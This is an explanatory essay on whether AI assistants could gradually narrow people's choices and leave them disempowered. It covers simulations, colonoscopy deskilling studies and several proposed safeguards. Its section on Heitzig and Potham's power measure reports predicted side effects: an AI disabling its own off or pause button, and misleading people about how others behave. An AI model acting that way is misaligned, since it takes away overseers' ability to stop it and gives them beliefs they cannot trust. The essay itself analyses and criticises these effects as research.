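Narrower choices can harm society even when each person's average reward stays the same. In the first run of the simulation, the action with a reward of 100 succeeds only 1 per cent of the time and is worth no more on average than the others, so a person who gives it up loses nothing on average. But if 250,000 people try it, about 2,500 succeed, and if their successes are inventions or cures, everyone benefits. Mitelut and colleagues expect such high-risk, high-reward options to become harder to pursue,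 because an AI may learn to offer people whatever gratifies them quickly. They present this as an intuition, and the simulation does not test it.

The mechanism in the claim does not by itself push people toward the same choices. The simulated AI follows each person's own leading option, which is determined by chance if the options are interchangeable. A population of such people would look like the first row of the table. Perfect knowledge also helps keep society varied, because an AI that knows each person exactly can serve unusual tastes, while one that knows little about individuals is more likely to recommend whatever is popular.

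The result changes if people start with a shared preference. In the earlier two-option model, each value drifts by up to s per step and the AI adds s/200 to the leader. If everyone starts with cooking ahead of walking by d, the chance that drift ever erases this lead is e^(−0.015d/s). If the lead is erased, either option is then equally likely to win. Cooking therefore wins in the long run for a share of 1 − ½e^(−0.015d/s) of the population. If d is 46s, or about 9,200 nudges, that share is 75 per cent. Without the AI, drift would eventually erase the shared preference, and after 100,000 steps cooking would be ahead for only 57 per cent. A perfectly informed AI can therefore make a majority taste permanent, though a quarter of people in this example still end up preferring walking.

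The effect could be stronger if a few companies supplied everyone's assistant. Jedlička (2026) writes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that seven large American technology companies and a handful of other corporations control leading AI research. The 1.5 million conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied were all with one assistant, Claude, in a single week.

Competing assistants may also resemble one another because they learn from overlapping text. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about them, and the pattern entered the training data of later models. Even models from other companies can now adopt this personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney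 did little harm, but its spread shows that AI systems can come to share a quirk without anyone intending it.

Some studies have found that people who use the same AI become more alike in what they write or research, though the results are mixed. None has shown whole populations converging on one way of life.

### How unused options disappear

A person who loses interest in the violin can take it up again a week later, but after ten years without practice they may no longer be able to play the pieces they once knew. Their ability to return also depends on how many other people still play. A shop that sells strings might survive if a shared system steers 90 per cent of the population away from the violin, but close for lack of customers if it steers 99 per cent away. An orchestra that disbands may take a generation to rebuild, because it needs trained players and they need teachers.

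So options can vanish suddenly even if tastes change slowly, and the losses fall on people whose values never changed. The 2,500 people who still want to play lose their shop because of what the other 997,500 have come to prefer.

Options may disappear even before people stop using them. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to invest less in human skills that AI seems likely to replace. Fewer people then acquire those skills, which makes the replacement more likely. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case in radiology. Junior doctors learn to read scans from an AI's annotations, while senior doctors lose their unassisted skill through disuse. The AI then learns from doctors who mostly confirm its suggestions, and diagnoses become less varied.

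Evidence on whether skills fade comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the large intestine with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can flag suspicious spots on the video during the examination. A 2025 study in Poland measured how well doctors did without this help before and after they began using it routinely. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the share of unassisted examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of about a fifth.

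The study compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload could also have caused the drop. Sánchez treats the drop as a reason to investigate, not as proof of harm. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, using the AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. The loss of unassisted skill would therefore matter most if the AI failed or became unavailable.

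A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
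|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seemed to keep part of their gain, but it disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors. The three who had found growths least often at the start each performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The small decline among the experienced doctors could easily be due to chance.

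This trial doesn't refute the Polish result. It had no control group either, and the less experienced group's results after AI come mostly from four people. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports that doctors who had trained with AI performed better later, but it is a retrospective study of only six doctors.

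A person who only cooks might lose their other skills faster than these doctors would, because they get no practice at anything else, whereas the doctors all kept performing colonoscopies. The doctors also presumably wanted to find growths as much as ever, so any loss of skill came from relying on the tool, not from a change in what they valued. Nobody has yet documented an option disappearing because an AI drew people's interest away from it.

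### Whether the change could be undone

Someone who has lost interest in an option can easily return to it while it still exists, so the outcome depends on whether people's values return before the options disappear. At the rate of return used earlier, 1 per cent a day, half the change in values is gone in 69 days, and few skills or shops vanish in that time. At 0.01 per cent a day, losing half the change takes 19 years, which is long enough for a craft's last teachers to retire.

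Bringing an option back can also be harder than keeping it going. The violin shop will not reopen until someone expects 10,000 customers to return at about the same time, and no single customer can make that happen. Trivedi and colleagues describe this as a problem of multiple equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour that each sustain themselves once established. They argue that a powerful AI can tip a society from one pattern into a worse one, and that getting out again may be difficult or impossible. Details as small as the timing of a release or the design of an interface could decide which pattern takes hold. Their argument is theoretical, and they give no example of a society that AI has irreversibly changed in this way.

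They also describe a slower process, in which people develop their skills and habits in a world that already contains AI. These people have no earlier baseline for their values to return to, so the tendency of values to drift back would protect today's adults better than their grandchildren.

Trivedi and colleagues want designers to distinguish tools that expand people's options from tools that narrow them by replacing human decisions. A system that presents options and defers to human judgement leaves people a real role in the decision, while one that handles a task from start to finish may leave them only a nominal role. This test is better at detecting automation than influence on values, however. The simulated AI looks harmless by this test because it only makes a suggestion and the person decides.

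They also argue that, in both cases, measuring what a person and an AI achieve together will miss a slow decline in what the person can do alone. For example, a hospital that recorded only AI-assisted colonoscopies could see its results improve while its doctors' unassisted skill declined.

### Political and economic control

People can lose interest in walking without losing their jobs or their votes. Narrower values would have to affect work, property or government before people lost control of their societies. A small change could be enough if it moved everyone in the same direction. In an election that splits 51 to 49, an assistant that switched just over 1 per cent of voters to the losing side would reverse the result. But voters could reverse it again at the next election, so this is still far from a permanent loss of control.

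*Gradual Disempowerment* has a much more detailed account of how people could permanently lose control without any AI seizing power. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states now serve human preferences fairly well. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, but these systems also need human work and thought to function at all.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most roles. Firms and states that keep humans in charge fall behind competitors that don't.
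3. People lose income and bargaining power. Labour now receives about 60 per cent of the United States' economic output, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. If wages disappear, the economy has less reason to produce what people want.
4. States come to live off taxes on AI profits and depend less on their citizens, as some oil-rich states already do. AI security forces also remove the check that human soldiers and police provide when they refuse orders.
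5. Losses in one area spread to others. Firms that profit from AI use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Remedies can backfire too, since people who live on state payments depend on a state that no longer depends on them.
6. People end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps even to secure their own survival.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but lose influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment resembles domestication. In both arguments, every AI involved can do exactly what its users ask.

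But the causes are different. The first four steps could all happen even if human values never changed. A firm replaces its workers because machines cost less, whether or not the workers' values have changed. And people whose tastes narrowed would keep much of their bargaining power if firms still needed their labour and states still needed their taxes. Evidence for Gradual Disempowerment is therefore not evidence that narrowing values leads to catastrophe, and a flaw in the simulation by Mitelut and colleagues would not count against Gradual Disempowerment.

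*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) shows this dependence on economics. Its flowchart of gradual loss of control is based on a scenario of gradual disempowerment. The flowchart runs from AI capability to widespread use, then to human job losses, and finally to people who cannot afford to live, with no step in which their values change.

Values matter more in Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture. They expect AI companions to take over roles such as friend, adviser and therapist, and AI-made content to exploit psychological weaknesses more effectively. This could make people less willing to resist the other changes. But competition is still the driving force, because the ideas and products that spread best crowd out the rest, whether or not they are good for people.

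The idea of a slow loss of control is older than either argument. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a society that gets better and better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, while people gradually lose the ability to steer it towards anything else. Mitelut and colleagues call this scenario plausible.

### Which links have evidence

| Link | What researchers have observed | What remains conjecture |
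|---|---|---|
| Many people narrow in the same direction | Some AI users become more alike in what they write or research | Whole populations settle on the same few ways of life |
| Neglected options disappear | Unassisted skill fell in one study of colonoscopy but not in another | Options vanish because AI has changed what people value |
| The change cannot be undone | Nothing yet for AI, though models show how it could happen | Values or options fail to recover once people want them back |
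| It reaches political and economic control | States that live off oil can become less responsive to citizens | Narrower values cost people their political and economic power |

The whole chain is less likely to hold than any single link. If each link had a 50 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the chance of all four holding would be about 6 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be about 66 per cent. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and these figures also assume that individual choices do narrow. Still, a 6 per cent chance of permanently losing control would be serious enough to justify research.

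### Needs that resist change

Hunger and the need for sleep limit how far values can move, and the need for company may too. Mitelut and colleagues partly accept this, but reply that such needs can be satisfied in a world where people control almost nothing. They draw on self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, which holds that people need to feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. Mitelut and colleagues point out that enslaved people could feel connected to one another, competent at forced labour and autonomous in choosing among the few options left to them.

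This shows that basic needs don't guarantee political or economic control, but not that all of people's other values will give way. Mitelut and colleagues describe a range, from hunger, which is nearly fixed, to the desire for a particular food, which is flexible. They suggest that an AI might put pressure on the most flexible goals first, such as social ones, until human relationships shrink to some acceptable minimum. An AI that did this to make its own task easier would have an instrumental goal, which the original claim rules out.

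Another objection is that giving up control in return for safety is normal. Single cells did so when they joined to form larger organisms, and people accept laws to live together. Mitelut and colleagues ask who could decide to hand over nearly all of humanity's control, and whether that would ever be safe. The second question matters more, because people who handed nearly all control to AI might not be able to take it back, whereas people who accepted laws kept the power to change them.

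### Rivals and resistance

Competition between assistants could preserve variety. If four companies each steered their users towards a different option, society would keep all four. This protection disappears if the companies copy one another, or if their users already share a preference and every assistant follows it.

Jedlička objects more broadly that Gradual Disempowerment and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh include feedback that worsens the danger but none that restrains it, and that both depict societies sliding into disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have fought over new technologies and changed how societies used them. Jedlička adds that people also respond to what they expect, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of losing control to AI could therefore provoke resistance long before anyone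 loses it, an upheaval Jedlička calls a social singularity.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that the institutions people would use to resist are under the same pressures as everything else, and that those who adopt AI will outcompete those who refuse. For example, a government that slowed AI down might fall behind its rivals. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect conflict, but the people resisting could lose. The objection is stronger against a slow change in tastes than against economic competition, because a person can easily ignore an assistant's suggestion, while a firm that ignores cheaper labour may go bankrupt.

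### Feeling in control and being in control

Mitelut and colleagues argue that people might not notice their choices narrowing, and so might not correct course, because feeling in control differs from being in control. They support this distinction with research in psychology. In one theory, the brain predicts what an action will do, and the person feels that they caused the result if the prediction matches what they sense. In another, people consciously compare what they intended with what happened. Both processes can go wrong. In a 2005 experiment by Sato and Yasuda, people felt that they had caused outside events that happened to match their predictions. Other researchers have found that people sometimes prefer an action they can control to one with a better result.

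These findings are limited evidence about how people judge whether they control their career or their government, because the brain makes many of the comparisons within about a second. People also judge political control by other means, such as whether an election changes anything.

The simulated person's feeling of control is not an illusion, because they really do decide what to do each evening. But their wants have changed, and they can't learn where an intention came from by seeing that the result matches it. This part of the argument is sound and doesn't depend on the experiments.

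But people have other ways to notice. A diary would show that someone had cooked for 300 evenings in a row, and surveys could show that a whole country's choices were narrowing. People who notice might not change anything, since someone who has come to love cooking may be pleased with the diary. The people most likely to object are those who never used the assistant and still want the other options. Mitelut and colleagues expect AI users to outcompete such people at work and eventually in politics. If they are right, competition could leave those who object without the power to change course, even if nobody has any illusion of being in control.

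## Choosing a safeguard and testing it

People who notice the narrowing late may be unable to reverse it, so there is reason to build in protection from the start. The objectives that kept a person's two activities going did so only by performing no better than an AI that said nothing. A growing supply of new options helps only if the AI recommends them. Most other proposals try to measure what a person stands to lose and make the AI take that into account.

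### Five cases to try on any proposal

Suppose again that a person has four evening activities and an assistant. A safeguard should be able to handle each of these events:

- **Lost interest.** The person stops wanting three activities that are all still available. The safeguard should register the change, since this is what happens in the simulation. It need not prevent it, because the person may have lost nothing.
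- **Lost option.** An activity that the person no longer wants becomes unavailable. This should count as a cost, because the taste for it may return.
- **Total loss.** The person's last alternative disappears. This should count for more than losing one option of many.
- **Welcome growth.** A teacher inspires a lifelong love of the violin. The safeguard should let this happen.
- **Bystander.** The assistant helps the person by taking an option away from a housemate.

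### A hard limit on influence

In one run of their simulation, Mitelut and colleagues tried the simplest safeguard, a hard limit on how far the AI could influence the person. Such a limit stops the nudges from piling up. In the earlier two-option calculation, an AI that always recommends the leader widens the average gap from 65s to 94s over 10,000 steps, where s is the largest random change in one step. If the AI can add no more than 5s to either option, the average gap can't exceed 70s.

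The limit has to apply to the total of the AI's nudges, because each one is already tiny. It also has to count only the AI's influence and exclude everything else that changes a person. This is easy in a simulation, since the programmer knows the size of every nudge. With a real person, someone would have to estimate what that person would have come to want without the AI.

Even a perfect limit leaves some cases unsolved. It caps the violin teacher's influence as strictly as the recommender's, and it doesn't stop an AI from removing options without changing what anyone wants, as in the mouse's world.

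### The agency formula and its flaw

In their 2023 preprint, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew also proposed a formula for agency. It adds up the values of a person's goals after multiplying the value of any goal that has lost value by a penalty factor. The AI should prefer actions that keep the total high.

Suppose a person has two goals worth 5 each, for a total of 10, and the penalty factor is −10. An action that raises the first goal to 12 and lowers the second to 1 scores 12 − 10 × 1 = 2, which is less than 10, so the AI rejects it. But if the action destroys the second goal, the score is 12 − 10 × 0 = 12, and the AI accepts it.

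The formula goes wrong because the penalty multiplies what remains of the goal instead of what the person has lost, so smaller losses get larger penalties. The obvious repair is to add up the new values and subtract 10 points for every point lost.

| Goal values afterwards | Original score | Accepted? | Score with the drop penalised | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 5 | 17 | Yes | 17 | Yes |
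| 12 and 4 | −28 | No | 6 | No |
| 12 and 1 | 2 | No | −27 | No |
| 12 and 0 | 12 | Yes | −38 | No |

The repaired formula ranks the losses correctly, but a large enough gain can still outweigh any of them. If the first goal rose above 60, as it could if values reinforce themselves, the AI would accept the destruction of the second. Multiplying the goal values instead of adding them would solve this, because the product starts at 25 and drops to 0 if either goal reaches 0, however high the other is.

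A more serious problem remains, shown in the first row of the table. All three versions of the formula count a change from 5 and 5 to 12 and 5, the kind that nudges cause in the simulation, as pure gain. But under the choice rule from the cooking example, a person whose options are worth 12 and 5 picks the first one 99.9 per cent of the time, so the formula would allow the outcome that Mitelut and colleagues designed it to prevent.

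The value of a goal could instead mean how well the person will be able to pursue it. That would fit *Position*, which calls for explicit, forward-looking evaluations of agency. But even then, no goal's value falls while all the actions remain available.

The formula also needs a fair baseline. Random drift lowers some of a person's values whatever the AI does, so comparing each value with its past level would blame the AI for changes it did not cause. Comparing it with the value the person would have had without the AI would avoid this, but would again require estimating what would have happened.

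### Empowerment

Another approach ignores what people want and measures what they can bring about. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the state that follows:

E = max I(a; s′)

Here a is the action, s′ is the resulting state, and I is the mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. The maximum covers all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Empowerment is log₂ k bits if each of k actions reliably leads to a different outcome, and 0 if the outcome is the same whatever the agent does or depends only on chance.

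Christoph Salge and Polani discussed using empowerment to guide machines that interact with people. Empowerment is hard to compute, and *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes two later ways of making it practical. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues replaced it with the spread of the final states a person would reach by acting at random. In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues approximated it with learned representations of states. Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues took a related approach in 2021, training agents to help others by increasing the number of states the others could reach.

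An assistant of this kind can be useful without guessing what anyone wants. For example, it might unlock a door so that the person can reach more rooms. It would also protect options the person has no interest in, which the flexibility measure did not do once tastes were fixed.

| Outcomes the person can reach | Empowerment | Cost of losing one more |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.42 bits |
| 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.58 bits |
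| 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1 | 0 bits | – |

Losing the last alternative reduces empowerment the most, as it should. But the person who comes to want only cooking has 2 bits of empowerment both before and after the change, because they can still reach all four outcomes. Empowerment therefore does not measure the loss of interest in the simulation.

Empowerment also treats every outcome as equally worth reaching. Four ways to spend an evening count the same as four nearly identical brands of soap. An AI that maximised empowerment would keep adding options long after the person could no longer handle them.

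### Measuring the power to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham designed an alternative that counts, roughly, how many different goals a person could reach if they had them. The AI neither knows nor guesses which goals the person actually has. It considers a wide range of possible goals, each defined as a set of states of the world that the person might want to reach. The calculation has five steps:

1. For each possible goal, the AI predicts how the person would act if they had it. The prediction mixes habit with imperfect reasoning. It also assumes that the person is cautious, expecting the worst of whatever actions the AI has not ruled out.
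2. From this, the AI calculates the probability V that the person would reach the goal, given what the AI and other people are likely to do.
3. It squares these probabilities and adds them up to get X. The person's power is W = log₂ X, measured in bits.
4. It combines people by adding up 1/X for everyone, raising the sum to a power slightly above 1, and making the result negative. Higher scores are better.
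5. It adds up the scores over future moments, with later ones counting slightly less, and favours actions that lead to higher totals.

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes a person can reliably bring about. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2 and a power of 1 bit. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, each with two different outcomes, has four possible goals, each achievable with probability ½. That gives X = 4 × ¼ = 1 and a power of 0 bits.

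The AI favours better actions but doesn't always take the best one. Heitzig and Potham chose this as a hedge against Goodhart's law, because their measure probably misses some important aspects of power, and maximising it could drive those aspects to extreme values.

An experiment tested the idea in a small grid. A simulated person wanted to reach a green square behind a locked door, and a robot treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way without knowing where the person wanted to go. The test shows that this objective can produce helpful behaviour. But it involved only one person, whose wants the robot could not change, so it provides little evidence on whether an AI would narrow human choices.

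### The 2026 version

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived most of the formulas from explicit requirements. For example, relabeling the goals or adding one that a person cannot reach should not change that person's power. Shifting probability from a goal they are unlikely to reach to one they are more likely to reach should increase it. Making every goal more remote to the same degree should not change which of two situations gives more power, and the powers in two unrelated situations should add up.

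Together, these requirements force the formula for a single person into the form

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, with ζ > 1,

where C is now the probability of reaching a goal, reduced the longer it takes. The usual choice is again ζ = 2. For several people, the combined power is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where ξ sets how strongly the measure protects those with the least power. The AI then aims for high long-term power:

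L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ].

The inner sum runs over future moments t, and E averages over what might happen. The discount factor γ makes later moments count less, η penalises power that rises and falls over time, and ρ penalises uncertainty. With η = 1 and no discounting, a person with 1 bit at each of two moments contributes ½ + ½ = 1 to the sum. A person with 0 bits and then 2 contributes 1 + ¼ = 1.25, which is worse even though both people average 1 bit.

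The requirements leave some choices open. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula for C because it was the simplest that met them, and ξ, η and ρ are ethical choices. The paper contains proofs about simplified situations but no experiments, which Heitzig and Potham leave to a companion paper.

### How such an AI would behave

Some of the predicted behaviour is attractive. For example, the AI would keep its menus short, because people choose less reliably from long ones. If wanting an option multiplies the odds of choosing it by 7.4, the best menu has about six options.

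| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the one wanted | Power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71% | 1.02 bits | 2 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |

The AI would also sometimes ask people to confirm an order. In one example, the person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of the result by 1 per cent. Obeying at once gives a discounted chance of 0.89 that the person gets what they want. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.96, and asking for a second then lowers it slightly.

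Other predictions are that the AI would follow social norms and share resources fairly evenly. It would also make binding commitments about how it will respond, such as putting accurate labels on its buttons, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

Heitzig and Potham also admit less reassuring side effects. If the AI gives people a lot of help, they lose power when it stops working, so it would usually disable a button that would destroy it. It might even disable a pause button if it considered itself useful enough or expected people to press the button too often. It might mislead people about how others will behave if accurate beliefs would make them cooperate less well. It might also gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

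An AI that protects itself to keep helping people has an instrumental goal, and one that manages people's beliefs about each other is not truthful. The safeguard could therefore introduce the two faults that Mitelut and colleagues assumed the AI would not have. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising false beliefs directly. They also note that the side effects occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it, and they leave open whether such effects are undesirable. They are clearly undesirable from the standpoint of non-domination, because people who cannot switch off an adviser depend on its goodwill.

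Helpful AI can also leave people dependent on it. Heitzig and Potham propose making the AI assume a small, constant chance that it will start to act at random or even to reduce human power. This assumption would give the AI a reason to preserve people's skills, such as a doctor's ability to find growths without its help.

### Wants, habits and the power measure

Lost interest is a harder test for this measure, because the measure counts each possible goal the same whether or not the person has it. If someone comes to want only to cook, but could still go for a walk if they wanted to, their power stays at 2 bits.

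The measure does register habits that prevent people from acting on their wants. Suppose a person cooks out of habit on some share of evenings, whatever they want, and otherwise does exactly what they want. If the habit takes over on half of all evenings, they always cook when they want to, but achieve each of the other three goals only half the time when they want it. Then X = 1 + 3 × ¼ = 1.75, and their power is 0.81 bits. If the habit takes over on nine evenings out of ten, their power is only 0.04 bits. The measure can therefore distinguish a person who happily cooks every night from one who can't stop, even if both cook equally often.

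An AI that used this objective alone would still be unlikely to cause the narrowing in the simulation, because it would have no basis for choosing which activity to recommend. It would keep several options open and leave the choice to the person. However, the person would lose advice based on what they like.

Heitzig and Potham mention two ways to combine their measure with more specific help, but neither solves the problem. One lets an AI pursue another objective as long as human power does not fall. A recommender that always promoted the leading option would meet that condition, because every option would remain available.

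The other approach is to let the AI learn a person's goals and weight each possible goal by how likely the person is to have it. The AI then protects other choices less as it learns more about what the person currently wants. If it believes that the person wants to cook on 97 per cent of evenings and to do each of the other three activities on 1 per cent, removing walking lowers the weighted sum by 1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent under equal weights.

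### When helping one person costs another

Most of these measures concern one person, but assistants act in places that people share. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated worlds containing an assistant, the user it helps and a bystander. The assistant tried only to benefit its user, but it reduced the bystander's power in 27 to 96 per cent of the software-generated worlds. The share depended strongly on the assistant's objective and abilities, not only on the world's layout.

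For example, suppose an assistant could book a shared kitchen for every evening. The booking would raise its user's options from three to four, but the user's housemate, who can now cook or read, would only be able to read. The user's empowerment would rise from 1.58 to 2 bits, so an assistant that counted only the user's empowerment would make the booking. Ignoring the exponent slightly above 1, the score on Heitzig and Potham's combined measure would fall from −(⅓ + ½) = −0.83 to −(¼ + 1) = −1.25, so an AI that used this measure would leave the kitchen free.

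That protection is weaker when more people benefit. With ξ = 1, no gain to one other person who already has at least two options can make up for taking away someone's last alternative. But if two housemates each went from two options to five, the third could drop from two options to one and the combined score would still rise, from −1.5 to −1.4. In general, the measure protects a person's last alternative against any gains to 2^ξ − 1 others who start with two options each. Protecting one person against a million such others requires a ξ of about 20.

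A high ξ makes the AI give little weight to anything except the people with the least power, which may be an acceptable tradeoff in some settings and not in others. The AI can also protect only bystanders who are included in its model of the world.

### Penalties for side effects

Some of these ideas come from earlier work on keeping AI systems from causing unintended damage. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed penalising an AI for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. In 2020, Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises an AI for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals.

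Heitzig and Potham point out that both methods measure what the AI could still do, not what people could do. A robot might keep its own access to every room while locking its owner out. Turner's version penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so it discourages some changes that people would welcome.

Neither penalty would count a person's loss of interest unless the description of the world included their state of mind. If it did, Krakovna's penalty would apply whenever an AI made it hard to return to an earlier state of mind. But it would apply equally to teaching someone to read, since a reader cannot easily become illiterate again.

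Researchers in this line of work now use the two proposals mainly as building blocks. Heitzig and Potham's formula includes the probability of reaching a goal, which they describe as a hybrid of the two proposals, applied to people instead of the machine.

### Limiting how preferences change

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so designers should govern that influence directly. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. They would let an AI try to improve a person's well-being only within five constraints.

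| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The layers should not come into lasting conflict |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, the person should approve of what happened |
| Bounded influence | The AI should not shift preferences too far or too fast |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind the person's preferences should not grow |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the AI is of what the person wants, the more it should protect their future options |

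This is the only proposal that addresses changing wants in such detail, so it should do best on lost interest. But several of its constraints offer little protection against the AI in the original claim. A truthful AI easily satisfies epistemic integrity. Inner coherence becomes easier to satisfy as someone's preferences narrow, because a person who wants only one thing at every layer has no conflicts. The person who has come to love cooking will also approve at the end. And a perfectly informed AI is not uncertain about present preferences, so the duty to protect options would apply only if those preferences were in conflict or likely to change, both of which successful narrowing makes less likely.

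The remaining safeguard is bounded influence. Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences under the AI with those under a baseline, usually minimal intervention. They limit the distance between the two at every step and the sum of these distances over time. The second limit is the important one because it catches small nudges that add up.

Lasting changes add much more to the sum than temporary ones. A shift of one point that fades by 1 per cent per step adds up to 100 over time. If the same shift never fades, its total reaches 100 after 100 steps and keeps growing. This strictness seems right for a recommender, but a lifelong love of music would exceed any fixed limit. Kanwal and Tran therefore let the baseline vary, so designers might compare an AI tutor with a human one.

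As written, the constraint can also miss an AI's influence because it takes the average before measuring the distance. Suppose cooking and walking start level, and an AI promotes whichever gets ahead by chance. Half of the people end up choosing only cooking and the other half only walking. The expected shares are 50 per cent each, the same as without the AI, so the measured influence is zero if preferences are represented by choice shares. Designers could fix this by calculating the distance for each person before averaging.

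Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a starting point. They have not tested it, and they leave open the size of the limits, the measures of distance and the choice of baseline. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful path, as in addiction, where respecting agency may mean stepping in.

### Cost, computation and paternalism

Protecting options makes an assistant less useful when one option is better from the start, or when advice improves an activity by helping the person do it well. In the cooking example, 50 recommendations of cooking raised its value to 15.1 points, while rotating the recommendations among the four activities would have raised each one to only about 11.3. But every activity started at about 10 points, so almost all of the difference is value that the nudges created. Judged by their original values, the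 person would lose almost nothing from rotation.

The calculations also take computing power, so Mitelut and colleagues say an AI should protect agency as far as the available computing resources allow. Kanwal and Tran suggest matching the effort to the system's influence, so that a system with weak and temporary effects needs only a simple check. In *Combodied Agents*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly accept almost complete delegation of routine, low-risk, reversible tasks, but say that tasks involving health and learning may call for explanation and consent.

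The calculations may be impossible for a real life. A world described by just 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, and any set of those states could be a goal. Heitzig and Potham reply that the AI can work with a limited set of goals and estimate the sums by sampling. They have a learning method for larger worlds, but are unsure whether its second phase, in which the AI learns its own policy, will reliably settle on one.

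A designer who chooses a limited set of goals also decides what counts as an option. With four activities, losing walking subtracts 0.42 bits. If the designer splits cooking into ten dishes, there are 13 goals, and losing walking subtracts only 0.12 bits. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate goal sets and models of the world, and they call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

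A different kind of objection is that safeguards can be paternalistic. A violinist who wants nothing but the violin might resent an assistant that keeps suggesting walks. Defenders of power measures can reply that keeping an option available does not push anyone to take it. This is a good answer for safeguards that preserve options, but it does not cover those that limit how far a person's tastes may change. Kanwal and Tran reply that a system people use every day will shape their tastes anyway, so the only choice is whether anyone governs how it does so.

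The objection becomes stronger when the AI judges what is good for people's agency. Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to take over more of these judgements, partly because they expect the harm to become too subtle for people to detect. People would then have to trust judgements they cannot check. An AI that maximised human power could also withhold something from a person because it predicted they would use it to harm themselves.

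Letting people switch off the safeguard would answer much of the objection, but the assistant's earlier advice might have influenced their decision. It would be fairer to ask people whether they want the safeguard before they start using the assistant, and again after a few weeks without the assistant.

### Combining and testing safeguards

No proposal handles all five cases. Measures of power protect available options but barely reflect what people have stopped wanting. An assistant could fill this gap by tracking the effective number of options a person chooses. If the number fell by half, for example, the assistant could show the person their record, stop recommending things for two weeks, and ask whether they were happy with the change. A violinist could say yes and carry on. This check would miss options that disappear after the person has stopped using them, so it would have to be used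 with a measure of power that also covered bystanders.

Researchers could first test any safeguard by simulating the five cases. These tests would take little work, since simple arithmetic was enough to reveal the flaw in the agency formula. They should include an AI that plans ahead and knows how the safeguard works. If the safeguard checks the effective number, for example, such an AI might recommend a neglected activity just often enough to avoid a warning.

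The trial of evening activities could include a fourth group, whose assistant recommends each person's favourite but has the safeguard. If the safeguard works, this group's choices would be about as varied as those of the group with no assistant, and its ratings of their evenings would not be much lower than those of the group whose assistant recommends favourites without the safeguard. The researchers should also ask housemates what they could no longer do, and check whether people in the safeguard group could still take up activities they had neglected.

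The table summarises how each proposal handles the five cases.

| Safeguard | Registers lost interest | Registers a lost option | Treats total loss as worst | Permits welcome growth | Protects bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit on influence | Limits the AI's part in it | No | No | Up to the limit | No |
| Agency formula of 2023 | No | Only if something of the goal remains | No, accepts it | Yes | No |
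| Agency formula, drop penalised | No | Yes | Yes, but large gains can outweigh it | Yes | No |
| Empowerment of the user | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
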